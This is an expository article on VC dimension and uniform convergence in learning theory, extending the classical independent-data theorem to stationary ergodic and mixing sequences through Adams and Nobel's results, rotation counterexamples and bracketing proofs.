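# VC dimension and learning from ergodic and dependent data

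## Learning from independent data and from a single sequence

The Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension measures the richness of a collection of yes-or-no prediction rules. Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis developed the idea around 1970, and it is now central to statistical learning theory, which studies when a rule that fits past examples will also fit new ones. The field's best-known theorem assumes that examples are drawn independently from one fixed source. Under that assumption, a finite VC dimension guarantees that a learner can find a nearly best rule in the collection, and the number of examples needed depends only on the dimension and the desired accuracy and confidence.

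Many datasets that people want to learn from are a single sequence, such as the daily level of a river or the price of a share. Each value depends on those before it, and nobody can rerun the sequence. Researchers start from the theorem for independent draws and study how much of it still holds for such data.

### Rules, loss and risk

A *rule* h assigns a label, 0 or 1, to every possible input. A *class* H is a set of rules that the learner fixes before seeing any data. For example, a class for flood warnings could contain, for each number *a*, the rule "predict a flood if the river level is at least *a* metres".

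Each example is a pair (x, y) of an input and its true label, and follows an unknown distribution P. The *loss* of a prediction is the penalty for it, here 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one. The *marginal risk* R(h) of a rule h is its expected loss on a fresh draw from P that is independent of the sample, which with this loss is the probability that h errs. The learner cannot compute R(h), but it can compute the *empirical risk* Rₙ(h), the fraction of the n sampled examples that h gets wrong. *Empirical risk minimization* (ERM) chooses the rule in the class with the lowest empirical risk.

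For a single rule chosen in advance, the law of large numbers brings Rₙ(h) close to R(h). ERM chooses its rule after looking at the sample, however, and in a large class some bad rule may fit the sample by luck. The remedy is to control all the rules at once, through the *uniform gap*

Γₙ = the largest value of |Rₙ(h) − R(h)| over all rules h in H.

*Uniform convergence* means that Γₙ tends to zero as n grows. It is enough to make ERM work. Let ĥ be the rule that ERM returns and h any other rule in the class. Then

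R(ĥ) ≤ Rₙ(ĥ) + Γₙ ≤ Rₙ(h) + Γₙ ≤ R(h) + 2Γₙ.

The outer steps hold by the definition of Γₙ, and the middle one holds because ĥ has the lowest empirical risk. The marginal risk of ERM's choice therefore exceeds the best in the class by at most twice the uniform gap. This argument applies to any fixed sample, so the bound holds however the sample was generated.

### Shattering and VC dimension

Whether the gap shrinks depends on how many different labellings the class can produce. A class *shatters* a set of k inputs if its rules produce all 2ᵏ possible labellings of them. The *VC dimension* of the class is the size of the largest set it shatters, or infinity if it shatters sets of every size. A class has dimension d if it shatters at least one set of size d and no set of size d + 1.

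A threshold rule on a line gives the label 1 to every x at or above some number a, and 0 to the rest. A single point can receive either label, since a can lie below it or above it. Two points x₁ < x₂ cannot receive the labels 1 and 0 in that order, because any threshold that gives x₁ the label 1 also gives it to x₂. The VC dimension of these rules is therefore 1.

In the class of intervals, each rule gives the label 1 to every x between a and b. An interval can contain both of the points 1 and 2, either one alone, or neither, so the class shatters that pair. No interval contains the outer two of three points without the middle one, so the VC dimension is 2.

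In these cases the VC dimension equals the number of adjustable parameters, but this is not always true. In *Understanding Machine Learning*, Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David (2014) give the example of rules built from the sine curve sin(θx). These rules have one parameter, θ, but infinite VC dimension, because a curve that oscillates fast enough can match any labelling of suitably placed points.

A finite dimension has a strong consequence for larger sets of points. Write m(n) for the *growth function*, the largest number of labellings that the class produces on any n inputs. Sauer's lemma bounds it by a sum of binomial coefficients:

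m(n) ≤ C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, d),

which is at most (en/d)ᵈ once n exceeds d + 1. The number of labellings thus grows as a power of n, while the number of conceivable labellings grows as 2ⁿ. On ten points, thresholds produce 11 labellings and intervals 56, out of 1,024. Both classes meet the bound exactly.

The proof shows the slightly stronger result that the number of labellings a class produces on a finite set S is at most the number of subsets of S that it shatters, counting the empty set. The lemma follows because no shattered subset has more than d points. The proof is by induction on the size of S. Let c be a point of S, and let S′ be the set of remaining points. The number of labellings of S equals the number of labellings of S′, plus one for each labelling of S′ that some rules extend with c = 0 and others with c = 1. By induction, there are at most as many labellings of S′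 as shattered subsets that omit c. The extra labellings come from pairs of rules that agree on S′ and differ at c. If these paired rules shatter a subset B of S′, they also shatter B together with c. So, by induction applied to the paired rules, there are at most as many extra labellings as shattered subsets that contain c. Adding the two bounds gives the result.

Theorems about uniform convergence often concern sets and their frequencies. They can be applied to a learner's errors through the *error set* of a rule h, the set of pairs (x, y) with h(x) ≠ y. The risk of the rule is the probability of its error set, and the empirical risk is the frequency of that set in the sample. The class of error sets has the same VC dimension as the class of rules. On pairs with distinct inputs and fixed labels, each labelling by a rule corresponds to exactly one pattern of errors, so the error sets shatter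 the pairs exactly when the rules shatter the inputs. If two pairs share an input but have opposite labels, every rule errs on exactly one of them, so no class of error sets can shatter them.

### The theorem for independent data

A class is *learnable* if there is a method that, for every accuracy ε and every δ between 0 and 1, returns a rule whose marginal risk is within ε of the lowest in the class with probability at least 1 − δ, once the sample is large enough. The required sample size may depend on ε and δ but not on the distribution P, which makes the guarantee *distribution-free*. This is *agnostic* learning because it does not assume that any rule in the class is good. *Realizable* learning also assumes that some rule in the class is always right. These guarantees are also called PAC learning, for "probably approximately correct".

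For independent draws from one distribution, and a class satisfying a mild technical condition described below, the following statements are equivalent:

- the class has finite VC dimension;
- uniform convergence holds over the class, at a distribution-free rate;
- the class is learnable;
- ERM learns the class.

Vapnik and Chervonenkis (1971) proved the uniform convergence result in *On the Uniform Convergence of Relative Frequencies of Events to Their Probabilities*. Blumer, Ehrenfeucht, Haussler and Warmuth later connected it to learnability.

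Learning is impossible when the VC dimension is infinite. Suppose the class shatters a set of 2n equally likely inputs. A sample of n examples shows the learner at most half of the set. Every labelling of the other inputs agrees with some rule in the class that also fits the labels already seen, so those labels carry no information about the rest. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David prove that, for any learning method, there is a labelling by some rule in the class on which the method has probability at least 1/7 of returning a rule that errs at least an eighth of the time. A class of infinite VC dimension shatters a set of 2n inputs for every n, so no sample size is enough.

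In the other direction, Vapnik and Chervonenkis proved an exponential inequality. For independent data and n ≥ 2/ε²,

P(Γₙ > ε) ≤ 4 · m(2n) · exp(−ε²n/8).

If the VC dimension is finite, Sauer's lemma bounds m(2n) by a polynomial in n. The exponential factor shrinks faster than this polynomial grows, so the right-hand side tends to zero as n increases, and it does not depend on P.

Their proof has three steps. The first adds a second sample of n examples, independent of the first. If some event's frequency in the first sample is more than ε away from its probability, then with probability at least one half its frequency in the second sample is within ε/2 of that probability, so the two frequencies differ by at least ε/2. The chance of a gap larger than ε is therefore at most twice the chance that the two frequencies of some event differ by at least ε/2. The second step fixes the 2n values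 and shuffles them, which changes no probabilities because independent draws from one distribution are equally likely in every order. For one event, the chance that its frequencies in the two shuffled halves differ by at least ε/2 is at most 2·exp(−ε²n/8). Finally, the events in the class pick out at most m(2n) different subsets of the 2n fixed values, and adding up their chances gives the inequality. The proof uses independence twice, for the second sample and for the shuffle.

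For threshold rules, m(2n) = 2n + 1. The inequality guarantees that all empirical risks are within 0.1 of the true ones with probability 95% when 4(2n + 1)·exp(−n/800) ≤ 0.05, which first holds at about 11,550 examples. The risk of ERM is then within 0.2 of the best threshold's. Getting it within 0.1 by the same argument requires empirical risks within 0.05 of the true ones, which takes about 51,000 examples. For one rule chosen in advance, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on averages of independent variables, guarantees accuracy 0.1 with 185 examples.

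Those large numbers owe much to the crude constants of the 1971 inequality. Sharper proofs give a sample size of order

(d + log(1/δ)) / ε²

for agnostic learning, and a matching lower bound shows that no method can do better than a constant factor below this. In the numerical case the expression equals about 400, before the constant. Solved for the gap, it means that Γₙ is of order √((d + log(1/δ))/n). Realizable learning is cheaper, with a sample size between orders (d + log(1/δ))/ε and (d·log(1/ε) + log(1/δ))/ε.

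The technical condition concerns measurability, meaning whether the events in the proof have well-defined probabilities. *PAC learnability versus VC dimension* (2011) proves that, under an additional set-theoretic axiom called Martin's Axiom, finite VC dimension is equivalent to learnability with no measurability assumption on the class. This equivalence does not guarantee that every *consistent* learner succeeds, where a consistent learner always returns a rule from the class that agrees with the whole sample. The paper left open whether a counterexample for such learners exists without additional axioms. *A Borel Concept Class of VC Dimension One* (2026) gives one, a class of dimension one and a consistent learner that fails to learn it. Countable classes avoid this problem because the largest gap over countably many rules always has a well-defined probability distribution.

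### Stationary, ergodic and mixing sequences

Sterkenburg (2023), in *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor*, notes that any application of the theorem depends on how well the problem matches the assumption of independent draws from one distribution. A river's daily levels, for example, are not independent. The weaker assumptions that replace independence can be ordered from weakest to strongest, with each excluding some sequences that the previous one allows.

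A random sequence X₁, X₂, … is *stationary* if, for every k and s, the block (X₁, …, Xₖ) has the same distribution as the block (Xₛ₊₁, …, Xₛ₊ₖ). Every observation then has the same distribution P, so marginal risk is well defined, but a single path may not be enough to learn P. Suppose someone picks one of two coins with equal probability, one landing heads 90% of the time and the other 10%, and then tosses that coin forever. The sequence is stationary, and each toss taken alone has probability one half of heads, but the frequency of heads along a path almost surely tends to 0.9 or 0.1.

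An *ergodic* process is a stationary process that avoids this defect. Its long-run frequencies along almost every single path equal the true probabilities. Adams and Nobel (2010), in *Uniform Convergence of Vapnik-Chervonenkis Classes under Ergodic Sampling*, give an equivalent definition in terms of dependence. Let A be any event about the first k observations, B any event of the same sort, and Bᵢ the event B moved i steps later. The process is ergodic if, for every k and all such A and B,

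(1/n) · [P(A and B₀) + P(A and B₁) + … + P(A and Bₙ₋₁)] → P(A) · P(B).

On average over the size of the time gap, then, early and late events become independent.

Averages can converge even when the dependence between observations never fades. In an *irrational rotation*, a point starts at a uniformly random position on a circle of circumference 1 and moves by the same irrational distance, such as √2 − 1, at each step. This process is ergodic, and the share of time the point spends in any arc tends to the arc's length. Yet the starting point exactly determines the point's position after any number of steps.

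*Mixing* conditions require the dependence itself to fade. The usual one in ergodic theory requires that P(A and Bᵢ) → P(A)·P(B) for each fixed pair of events, without averaging over i. The rotation fails this condition because the chance of being in the same half of the circle at two times keeps rising and falling as the gap between them grows.

Statisticians usually also want a rate that holds for all events at once. The coefficient α(a) is the largest value of |P(A and B) − P(A)·P(B)| over events A that depend only on the sequence up to some time and events B that depend only on the sequence from a steps later onward. A process is *α-mixing*, or strongly mixing, if α(a) tends to zero. The coefficient β(a) adds up such differences over partitions of the past and the future into events, and a process is *β-mixing* if β(a) tends to zero. Bradley (2005), in *Basic Properties of Strong Mixing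 Conditions*, records that 2α(a) ≤ β(a), so β-mixing implies α-mixing, but the converse is false.

A sequence of wet and dry days is β-mixing, for example, if the first day is equally likely to be either and each later day repeats the previous day's state with probability 0.9. In a Markov chain, where the future depends on the past only through the present, both coefficients reduce to comparing the states at two single times, as *On the central limit question for strictly stationary, reversible Markov chains* (2025) sets out. Here, α(a) = 0.8ᵃ/4 and β(a) = 0.8ᵃ/2, so β falls to about 0.05 after ten days.

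Mixing in ergodic theory is a weaker condition than α-mixing, and Bradley cautions readers about the terminology. A sequence built from daily tosses of a fair coin satisfies the first condition but not the second. Each day's value is the number between 0 and 1 whose binary digits are all the tosses so far, newest first, with the tosses going back indefinitely. Any fixed pair of events becomes independent as the number of days between them increases. But a later value contains every earlier one among its digits, so any event about the earlier value is also an event about the later one, however large the gap a between them. The coefficient α(a) therefore stays at 1/4, the largest value it can take.

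For stationary processes, independence implies β-mixing, β-mixing implies α-mixing, α-mixing implies mixing in the sense of ergodic theory, and mixing in that sense implies ergodicity. None of these implications can be reversed.

### Forecasting with windows of past values

A forecaster can turn an unlabelled sequence of river levels into labelled examples. Let W₁, W₂, … be the sequence and fix a window length k. The input at time t is the window (Wₜ, …, Wₜ₊ₖ₋₁), and the label is a yes-or-no fact about the next value, such as whether the river rises above flood level. A record of N values yields N − k such examples. A rule is then a function from k numbers to a label, and the class of rules that compare a weighted sum of the last k values with a threshold has VC dimension k + 1. Forecasting a number instead of a label requires a class of real-valued functions, for which the fat-shattering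 dimension, a relative of the VC dimension, is used instead. *Scale-Sensitive Shattering* (2026) determines the finest scale at which a finite fat-shattering dimension ensures uniform convergence.

If the original sequence is stationary, ergodic or β-mixing, so is the sequence of windowed examples. Each example is a function of k + 1 consecutive values, so an event about several examples is an event about a somewhat longer block of the original sequence. For a > k, the β-mixing coefficient of the examples at distance a is at most that of the original sequence at distance a − k.

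A forecaster who learns from windows would have dependent examples even if the river levels were independent from day to day, because neighbouring windows share k − 1 of their inputs and the label of one example is also an input of the next.

Forecasting also involves two kinds of risk. Marginal risk is the expected loss on a fresh window drawn independently of the record. *Next-step risk* is the expected loss on the next observation given the path so far, which is often what a forecaster cares about. The two are equal for independent examples but can differ for a sequence, because the recent path carries information about what comes next.

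Sauer's lemma and the "twice the gap" argument apply to windowed examples without change, since neither involves a probability distribution. The exponential inequality does not carry over directly, because a single path provides no independent second sample and shuffling its values changes their distribution. Adams and Nobel nevertheless proved that uniform convergence holds for every ergodic process when a countable class has finite VC dimension, so the 1971 proof used stronger assumptions than its qualitative conclusion required.

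## What finite VC dimension guarantees for every ergodic process

Adams and Nobel stated their theorem for sets and frequencies. Let X₁, X₂, … be a stationary ergodic process with values in a complete separable metric space, and let P be the distribution of a single observation. Let C be a countable family of Borel subsets of that space, and let

Γₙ = the largest value of |Pₙ(A) − P(A)| over all sets A in C,

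where Pₙ(A) is the fraction of X₁, …, Xₙ that lie in A. If C has finite VC dimension, then Γₙ → 0 with probability one. The condition on C does not involve the process, so a single family works for every ergodic process.

By the ergodic theorem, which extends the law of large numbers to ergodic processes, the frequency of visits to a single set converges to the set's probability along almost every path. The same holds simultaneously for every set in a countable family, because the exceptional paths for each set have probability zero, and so does the union of countably many such exceptions. But convergence can be much slower for some sets than for others, so the largest gap between frequency and probability across the family need not shrink to zero.

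Finite unions of intervals with rational endpoints show how this happens. This family is countable and has infinite VC dimension. Suppose the data are independent uniform draws from the interval between 0 and 1. For any sample, some union of tiny intervals covers every sampled point and has total length below 0.01. Its frequency is 1 and its probability is below 0.01, so Γₙ exceeds 0.99 at every sample size, although the frequency of each fixed union converges to its probability. The theorem rules this out for every countable family of finite VC dimension on any ergodic process.

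### The conditions and what is absent from them

A complete separable metric space has a notion of distance, a countable set of points that comes arbitrarily close to every point, and a limit for every sequence whose terms eventually get arbitrarily close to one another. Examples include the real line, windows of k numbers, and the continuous functions on an interval. The original proof needs this condition because it transfers the problem to the unit interval. *Uniform Approximation of Vapnik-Chervonenkis Classes* (Adams and Nobel, 2010) gives a different proof that does not need the condition. The Borel sets are the sets built from open sets by countable unions, countable intersections and complements, and they include practically every set that arises in applications.

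Ergodicity ensures that the frequencies converge to P. Without it, the frequencies in any stationary sequence still converge uniformly, but their limits may vary from path to path, as van Handel (2010) showed in *The Universal Glivenko-Cantelli Property*. In the earlier example of a randomly chosen coin, the limits are the probabilities for the coin in use.

The theorem does not require mixing, which earlier results for dependent data had assumed in some form. It applies both to independent tosses and to the irrational rotation, in which the starting point determines every later position.

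The guarantee also has no condition on the shape of the sets. They may have boundaries of positive probability, or be dense with dense complements. For example, for any Borel function g, the sets {g ≤ q} with q rational are nested, so their VC dimension is at most 1 and their frequencies converge uniformly.

The theorem gives no rate, because convergence can be arbitrarily slow when ergodicity is the only assumption. Shalizi and Kontorovich (2013) explain in *Predictive PAC Learning and Process Decompositions* that for each ergodic process, accuracy ε and δ, some sample size brings Γₙ below ε with probability at least 1 − δ. That size depends on the process, so the guarantee is not distribution-free.

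### Empirical risk minimization on an ergodic sequence

Let H be a countable class of rules with finite VC dimension, and let the examples (xₜ, yₜ) form a stationary ergodic process. The class of error sets of these rules is also countable and has the same VC dimension, so by the theorem the largest gap between empirical and marginal risk over H tends to zero with probability one. The marginal risk of ĥₙ, the rule that ERM returns after n examples, exceeds the lowest in the class by at most twice this gap, so it tends to that lowest risk. The learner does not need to know which ergodic process produced the data, or whether it mixes.

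Von Luxburg and Schölkopf (2008), in *Statistical Learning Theory*, mention forecasting from overlapping windows as a case where the usual assumption of independent examples fails. This result covers that case. For example, if river levels are stationary and ergodic, a forecaster who fits a weighted sum of the last k levels, with rational weights and a rational threshold, eventually predicts as well as the best rule of that form.

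The lowest marginal risk may be a limit that no rule in H attains. ERM can still always return a rule, because the empirical risk takes only the values 0, 1/n, 2/n, …, 1, so some rule in H must have the lowest. For example, suppose a point rotates by √2 − 1 at each step on a circle of circumference 1, and its label is 1 if its next position lies between 0 and 0.5. The correct rule is the arc from about 0.586 past zero to about 0.086, whose endpoints are irrational. Let H consist of the arcs with rational endpoints, which have VC dimension 3. No rule in H is always right, but some have risk arbitrarily close to zero, so the lowest marginal risk is zero.

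Every sample from this process has an arc in H that fits it perfectly. Once both labels have appeared, each end of ERM's arc lies between the same two neighbouring sampled positions as the corresponding end of the correct arc. After 100 steps the widest gap between neighbouring positions is about 0.012, so the risk of ERM's arc is below 0.025. The theorem gives no rate, but here one follows from the geometry of the rotation.

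Marginal risk is also meaningful for a learner who has only one path. Shalizi and Kontorovich point out that, for an ergodic process, a rule's marginal risk equals the long-run average of its expected losses at future steps, given the path so far. Because H is countable, the ergodic theorem holds for all its rules along almost every path, and therefore for whichever rule ERM picks. If the learner keeps using ĥₙ on the same sequence, its average loss tends to R(ĥₙ). This does not determine next-step risk, and *Conditional Risk Minimization for Stochastic Processes* (2015) stresses that such results concern only marginal or long-term risk.

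### Why the class must be countable

The theorem is false without some restriction on uncountable classes, and Adams and Nobel give a counterexample on the same rotating circle. Their class consists of the orbits of all points on the circle, where the *orbit* of a point x is the set of points that x reaches by rotating any whole number of steps forwards or backwards.

Two orbits either coincide or have no point in common. Any single point lies in one orbit and outside the others, so the class shatters it. If two points lie in the same orbit, no orbit separates them, and if they lie in different orbits, no orbit contains both. The class therefore shatters no pair of points, and its VC dimension is 1.

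An orbit is countable, so it has probability zero under the uniform distribution. The process starts at X₁ and moves only by the rotation, so every observation lies in the orbit of X₁. That orbit has empirical frequency 1 but probability 0, so Γₙ equals 1 at every sample size, with probability one.

This failure requires dependent data. If the observations were independent and uniform, then almost surely no two would share an orbit, and the largest frequency of any orbit would be 1/n. Van Handel notes that the class obeys the uniform law for every independent source and meets the measurability conditions normally required for independent data, but those conditions are too weak for ergodic data.

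A small change to the class makes ERM fail too. Let every true label be 1. For each orbit, the class contains a rule that gives the label 1 on the orbit and 0 elsewhere. Add one more rule, h₀, that gives the label 1 on three quarters of the circle. The VC dimension is now 2. The marginal risk of h₀ is 1/4, and every orbit rule has marginal risk 1. Once the path has visited the remaining quarter of the circle, h₀ has made an error, while the rule for the path's own orbit has made none, so ERM chooses that orbit rule. The rule never errs on the rest of the path, so its long-run loss there is 0 although its marginal risk is 1. For a countable class, the probability that any rule's long-run loss differs from its marginal risk is zero.

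### Readmitting half-spaces and other ordinary classes

Most classes used in practice are uncountable because their parameters range over the real numbers. Adams and Nobel extend the theorem to uncountable classes that meet an approximation condition. They call a class *nice* for a process if each Γₙ is measurable and if, for every ε > 0, the class has a countable subfamily whose limiting gap is within ε of the full class's, with probability one. The theorem then holds for that class and process. The orbits do not meet this condition. Any countable collection of orbits covers only countably many points, which the path almost surely never visits, so its gap is 0 while the gap of the full class is 1.

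One way to satisfy the condition for every process at once is *separability*, which the paper on uniform approximation uses. A class is separable if it has a countable subfamily such that every set A in the class is the limit of a sequence A₁, A₂, … from the subfamily. This means that each point in A is in all but finitely many of the sets Aⱼ, and each point outside A is in only finitely many of them. For any sample, a set far enough along the sequence contains the same sampled points as A and has nearly the same probability, so the largest gap over the full class equals the largest gap over the countable subfamily.

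The class of half-spaces, the sets of points x with w·x ≥ b, is separable. For a given w and b, choose rational weights wⱼ within 1/j² of w and a rational threshold bⱼ between b − 2/j and b − 1/j. A point with w·x ≥ b satisfies wⱼ·x ≥ bⱼ once j exceeds the length of x, because changing the weights then lowers the left side by less than 1/j, while the threshold is lower by more than 1/j. A point with w·x < b eventually fails the inequality, since the weights and threshold converge to w and b. Wu and Szpankowski (2026), in *Tight Stochastic Sequential Covers for General VC Classes with Unknown i.i.d. Features*, use the related fact that half-spaces with rational coefficients produce every labelling of a finite sample that half-spaces can produce. Half-spaces in m dimensions have VC dimension m + 1, so their frequencies converge uniformly for every ergodic process.

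The same method works for balls of any centre and radius and for convex polytopes with at most k faces. Adams and Nobel (2014), in *Entropy and the Uniform Mean Ergodic Theorem for a Family of Sets*, list both among the families with finite VC dimension. The method also works for regions where a polynomial of bounded degree is at least zero, such as the inside of an ellipse.

### Forecasting numbers

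A forecaster who predicts tomorrow's river level, not just whether there will be a flood, has a numerical loss. The gap is then the largest difference, over a class of functions f, between the sample average of f(Xᵢ) and its expectation. Adams and Nobel derived uniform convergence for such classes from the theorem for sets, under two conditions that each reduce functions to sets.

The first condition concerns the *level sets* of f, the sets where f is at most α. A class of functions is *VC-major* if the VC dimension of its level sets at each height α is below some bound that does not depend on α. Suppose first that all the functions lie between −M and M. If this range is divided into K equal steps, each function can be replaced by a staircase that is within 2M/K of it. The average of a staircase is a fixed combination of the frequencies of K level sets. By the theorem for sets, each of these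 frequencies converges uniformly, so the staircases' averages do too. The functions' averages are therefore eventually within about 4M/K of their expectations, and since K can be arbitrarily large, the gap tends to zero.

The functions can be unbounded if a single function F, the *envelope*, has finite expectation and is at least as large as every |f|. Discarding the observations where F exceeds M changes the limiting gap by at most 2E[F·1{F > M}], which is small for large M.

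This guarantee covers linear forecasts with absolute loss. If the forecast from a window x is w·x + b and the outcome is y, the loss is |y − w·x − b|. The points (x, y) where the loss is at most α form a slab between two parallel hyperplanes. A slab is the intersection of two half-spaces, and the class of such intersections has a finite VC dimension that depends only on the window length. If the weights are bounded and the river level has a finite average size, the losses have an envelope with finite expectation. If a forecaster then chooses weights whose average loss is within 1/n of the lowest, the marginal risk of the chosen forecast approaches the best among these forecasts, for every ergodic river.

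The second condition is that the class is *VC-graph*, meaning that the regions between the graphs of its functions and zero have finite VC dimension. For a bounded class, rescaled to take values between 0 and 1, Adams and Nobel attach to each Xᵢ an independent uniform number Uᵢ. Given Xᵢ, the chance that Uᵢ ≤ f(Xᵢ) is f(Xᵢ), so the expectation of f equals the probability that the pair (Xᵢ, Uᵢ) falls in the region for f. The pairs form a stationary ergodic process, so the theorem for sets applies to them. Replacing f(Xᵢ) by the indicator of Uᵢ ≤ f(Xᵢ) introduces errors that are independent given the path, and the classical theory bounds their largest average over the class by a term of order √(log n / n). The paper on uniform approximation extends the result to classes with an envelope of finite expectation.

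Every VC-graph class is VC-major. If the level sets at height α shatter some points, the graph regions shatter the same points placed at a height at or just above α. The converse fails for the increasing functions from the real line to [0, 1]. Their level sets are half-lines, which have VC dimension 1, but their graph regions shatter any number of points whose heights increase from left to right. Averages of increasing functions therefore converge uniformly for every ergodic process, even though finitely many parameters can't describe the class.

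A weaker requirement ignores small differences in value. A class *γ-shatters* a set of points if there is a level α such that, for every subset, some function in the class exceeds α + γ on the subset and lies below α − γ on the remaining points. The *fat-shattering dimension* at scale γ, or gap dimension, is the size of the largest set that the class γ-shatters. Adams and Nobel proved in *The Gap Dimension and Uniform Laws of Large Numbers for Ergodic Processes* (2010) that if a countable, uniformly bounded class has finite dimension at some scale γ, then for every stationary ergodic process its sample averages are eventually within 10γ of their expectations, uniformly over the class. If the dimension is finite at every scale, the sample averages converge uniformly to their expectations. For classes of sets, the dimension at any scale below 1/2 is the VC dimension, so the theorem for sets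 is a special case.

The class of functions from [0, 1] to [0, 1] with slope at most 1 in absolute value needs the version of the guarantee based on γ-shattering. The class is not VC-major, because its level sets can pick out any subset of any finite set of points. But to γ-shatter a set, some function must change by more than 2γ between each pair of neighbouring points, so the points must be more than 2γ apart. At most five points fit when γ = 0.1, and the same argument shows that the dimension is finite at every other scale.

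Adams and Nobel remark that small changes to their proof reduce the factor 10 to any number above 4, and van Handel's results reduce it to 2. A bracket is a pair of functions, one below and one above the functions it encloses, and its size is the expected difference between the two. Van Handel showed that, for any size above 2γ, finitely many brackets of that size enclose the whole class. The sample average of each function in the class lies between the sample averages of its bracket's two functions, and by the ergodic theorem these finitely many bracket averages converge to their expectations.

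## Why the ergodic theorem for VC classes is true

Brackets also give the simplest proof of the theorem for sets. The hard part is showing that a class of finite VC dimension can be covered by finitely many brackets of any given size, whatever the distribution. The proof uses brackets because the usual proof depends on independence.

### Why symmetrization fails

The 1971 proof's random swaps between the sample and a second, independent one are known as *symmetrization*. The modern form of this technique uses random signs σ₁, σ₂, …, which are independent of the data and of one another and equal +1 or −1 with probability one half each. If the observations are independent draws from one distribution, then for a class of functions f,

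E[ sup |(1/n) Σ f(Xᵢ) − E f(X)| ] ≤ 2 · E[ sup |(1/n) Σ σᵢ f(Xᵢ)| ],

where "sup" denotes the largest value over the class. Each sign stands for the choice of whether to swap the i-th observation with its counterpart in the second sample. The right-hand side is easy to bound for a class of sets, because only the signs are random once the data are fixed, and Sauer's lemma limits the number of labellings.

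Peskir and Weber show in *The Uniform Ergodic Theorem for Dynamical Systems* that this inequality can fail for a stationary ergodic sequence, even when the class contains only the function f(x) = x. In their example, the observations are Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, and two observations k steps apart have covariance 1/(k + 1). The sequence is mixing in the sense of ergodic theory.

Random signs cancel the covariances, so the signed sum has variance n, and the expected size of the signed average is at most 1/√n. Without the signs, the covariances add up, and the variance of the sum is

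n + 2 · [(n − 1)/2 + (n − 2)/3 + … + 1/n],

which is at least n log n. For 100 observations this variance is about 748. The left-hand side of the inequality is then about 0.218, while the right-hand side is at most 0.2. The ratio between the two sides grows like √(log n), so replacing the factor 2 by a larger constant does not help.

Both sides still tend to zero in this example. Peskir and Weber therefore left open a weaker statement, that uniform convergence follows whenever the largest signed average tends to zero. The orbits of the rotating circle form an uncountable class for which this statement is false. One orbit contains every observation and the others contain none, so the largest signed average is the absolute value of (1/n) Σ σᵢ, which tends to zero, yet Γₙ = 1 for every n. Adams and Nobel also cite Nobel's earlier result that the conditions on the number of labellings that ensure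 uniform convergence for independent data do not ensure it for ergodic data.

Another standard method compares blocks of the sequence with independent blocks. It works only if the dependence fades at a uniform rate, so it does not apply to the rotation.

### Approximating a class with finitely many cells

Most of Adams and Nobel's simpler proof concerns only the class and a single probability distribution P. It uses the process only in the final step.

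Let π be a partition of the space into finitely many measurable cells. A set A *cuts* a cell if the parts of the cell inside and outside A both have positive probability. The *π-boundary* of A is the union of the cells that A cuts. A class is *finitely approximable* under P if, for every ε > 0, there is a single finite partition π for which every set in the class has a π-boundary of probability at most ε.

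For example, let P be the uniform distribution on the interval from 0 to 1, and let the class consist of the sets [0, t). Divide the interval into 100 equal cells. The set [0, 0.437) contains the first 43 cells, cuts the cell [0.43, 0.44), and misses the rest. Every set in the class cuts at most one cell, so all boundaries have probability at most 0.01.

If P is not uniform, the cells should have small probability, not small length. *The Statistical Compass* (2026) brackets the half-lines this way, using a finite partition of the line into intervals of small probability. A point of large probability needs its own cell.

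The class of all Borel subsets of [0, 1] is not finitely approximable under the uniform distribution, because for any finite partition some Borel set contains exactly half of each cell. But the same class is finitely approximable if P is concentrated on countably many points. Finitely many of those points have all but ε of the probability, so a partition can give each of them its own cell and put everything else in one last cell.

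Adams and Nobel proved that a class with finite VC dimension is finitely approximable under every distribution. Uniform convergence follows from this result in two short steps, given next. The proof of the result comes after them.

### From a partition to brackets

In the example, [0, 0.437) lies between [0, 0.43), the union of the cells inside it, and [0, 0.44), the union of the cells that meet it. These two sets form a bracket of size 0.01. Every set [0, t) lies in one of 100 such brackets, with ends [0, k/100) and [0, (k + 1)/100) for k = 0, 1, …, 99.

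The construction works for any countable, finitely approximable class, with one adjustment. A set can meet a cell in a piece of probability zero. For example, the closed interval [0, 0.5] meets the cell [0.5, 0.51) only at the point 0.5. The set does not cut this cell, but the cell is neither inside nor outside the set. Adams and Nobel move all such pieces into one extra cell, which has probability zero because a countable class produces only countably many of them.

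Every other cell is now inside a given set A, outside it, or cut by it. Let A⁻ be the union of the cells inside A, and A⁺ the union of the cells that meet A. Then A⁻ ⊆ A ⊆ A⁺, and the difference between A⁺ and A⁻ has the same probability as the boundary, at most ε. The m original cells and the extra cell have at most 2ᵐ⁺¹ unions, so at most 4ᵐ⁺¹ brackets (A⁻, A⁺) enclose the whole class.

The same brackets work for a separable class. If A is the limit of a sequence of sets from the countable subfamily, then some bracket contains infinitely many sets of the sequence, so it also contains A.

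The orbits of the rotating circle show why this step needs countability or separability. Each orbit has probability zero, so it never splits a cell of a partition into two parts of positive probability, and a partition with a single cell already approximates every orbit up to probability zero. But removing the pieces of probability zero would remove every orbit, and together the orbits cover the circle. Finite VC dimension therefore makes even this class finitely approximable, but no finite collection of small brackets encloses it.

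Brackets for sets also yield brackets for functions. Suppose a VC-major class of functions takes values between −M and M. A function f in the class can be approximated by a staircase built from its level sets. Replacing each level set by the lower or upper end of its bracket gives two staircases, which enclose f after a shift by one step. If the steps have height at most ε and the brackets for the level sets have size ε/2M, this gives finitely many brackets for the functions, each of size at most 2ε.

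### From brackets to uniform convergence

The next step is the Blum–DeHardt argument, which takes its name from J. R. Blum and J. DeHardt. Suppose that finitely many brackets of size at most ε enclose the class, and let A be a set with bracket ends A⁻ and A⁺. Its frequency is at most that of A⁺, and its probability is at least that of A⁻, so

Pₙ(A) − P(A) ≤ Pₙ(A⁺) − P(A⁻) ≤ [Pₙ(A⁺) − P(A⁺)] + ε.

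In the same way,

P(A) − Pₙ(A) ≤ [P(A⁻) − Pₙ(A⁻)] + ε.

The gap Γₙ over the whole class is therefore at most ε plus the largest gap among the bracket ends. By the ergodic theorem, the gap for each end tends to zero along almost every path. Since there are only finitely many ends, Γₙ is eventually below 2ε. Taking ε = 1, 1/2, 1/3, … shows that Γₙ tends to zero with probability one.

Take the class of sets [0, t), and suppose that after n steps the frequency of each set [0, k/100) is within 0.005 of its probability. The frequency of [0, 0.437) lies between the frequencies of [0, 0.43) and [0, 0.44), so it is between 0.425 and 0.445. By the same reasoning, the frequency of every set in the class is within 0.015 of its probability.

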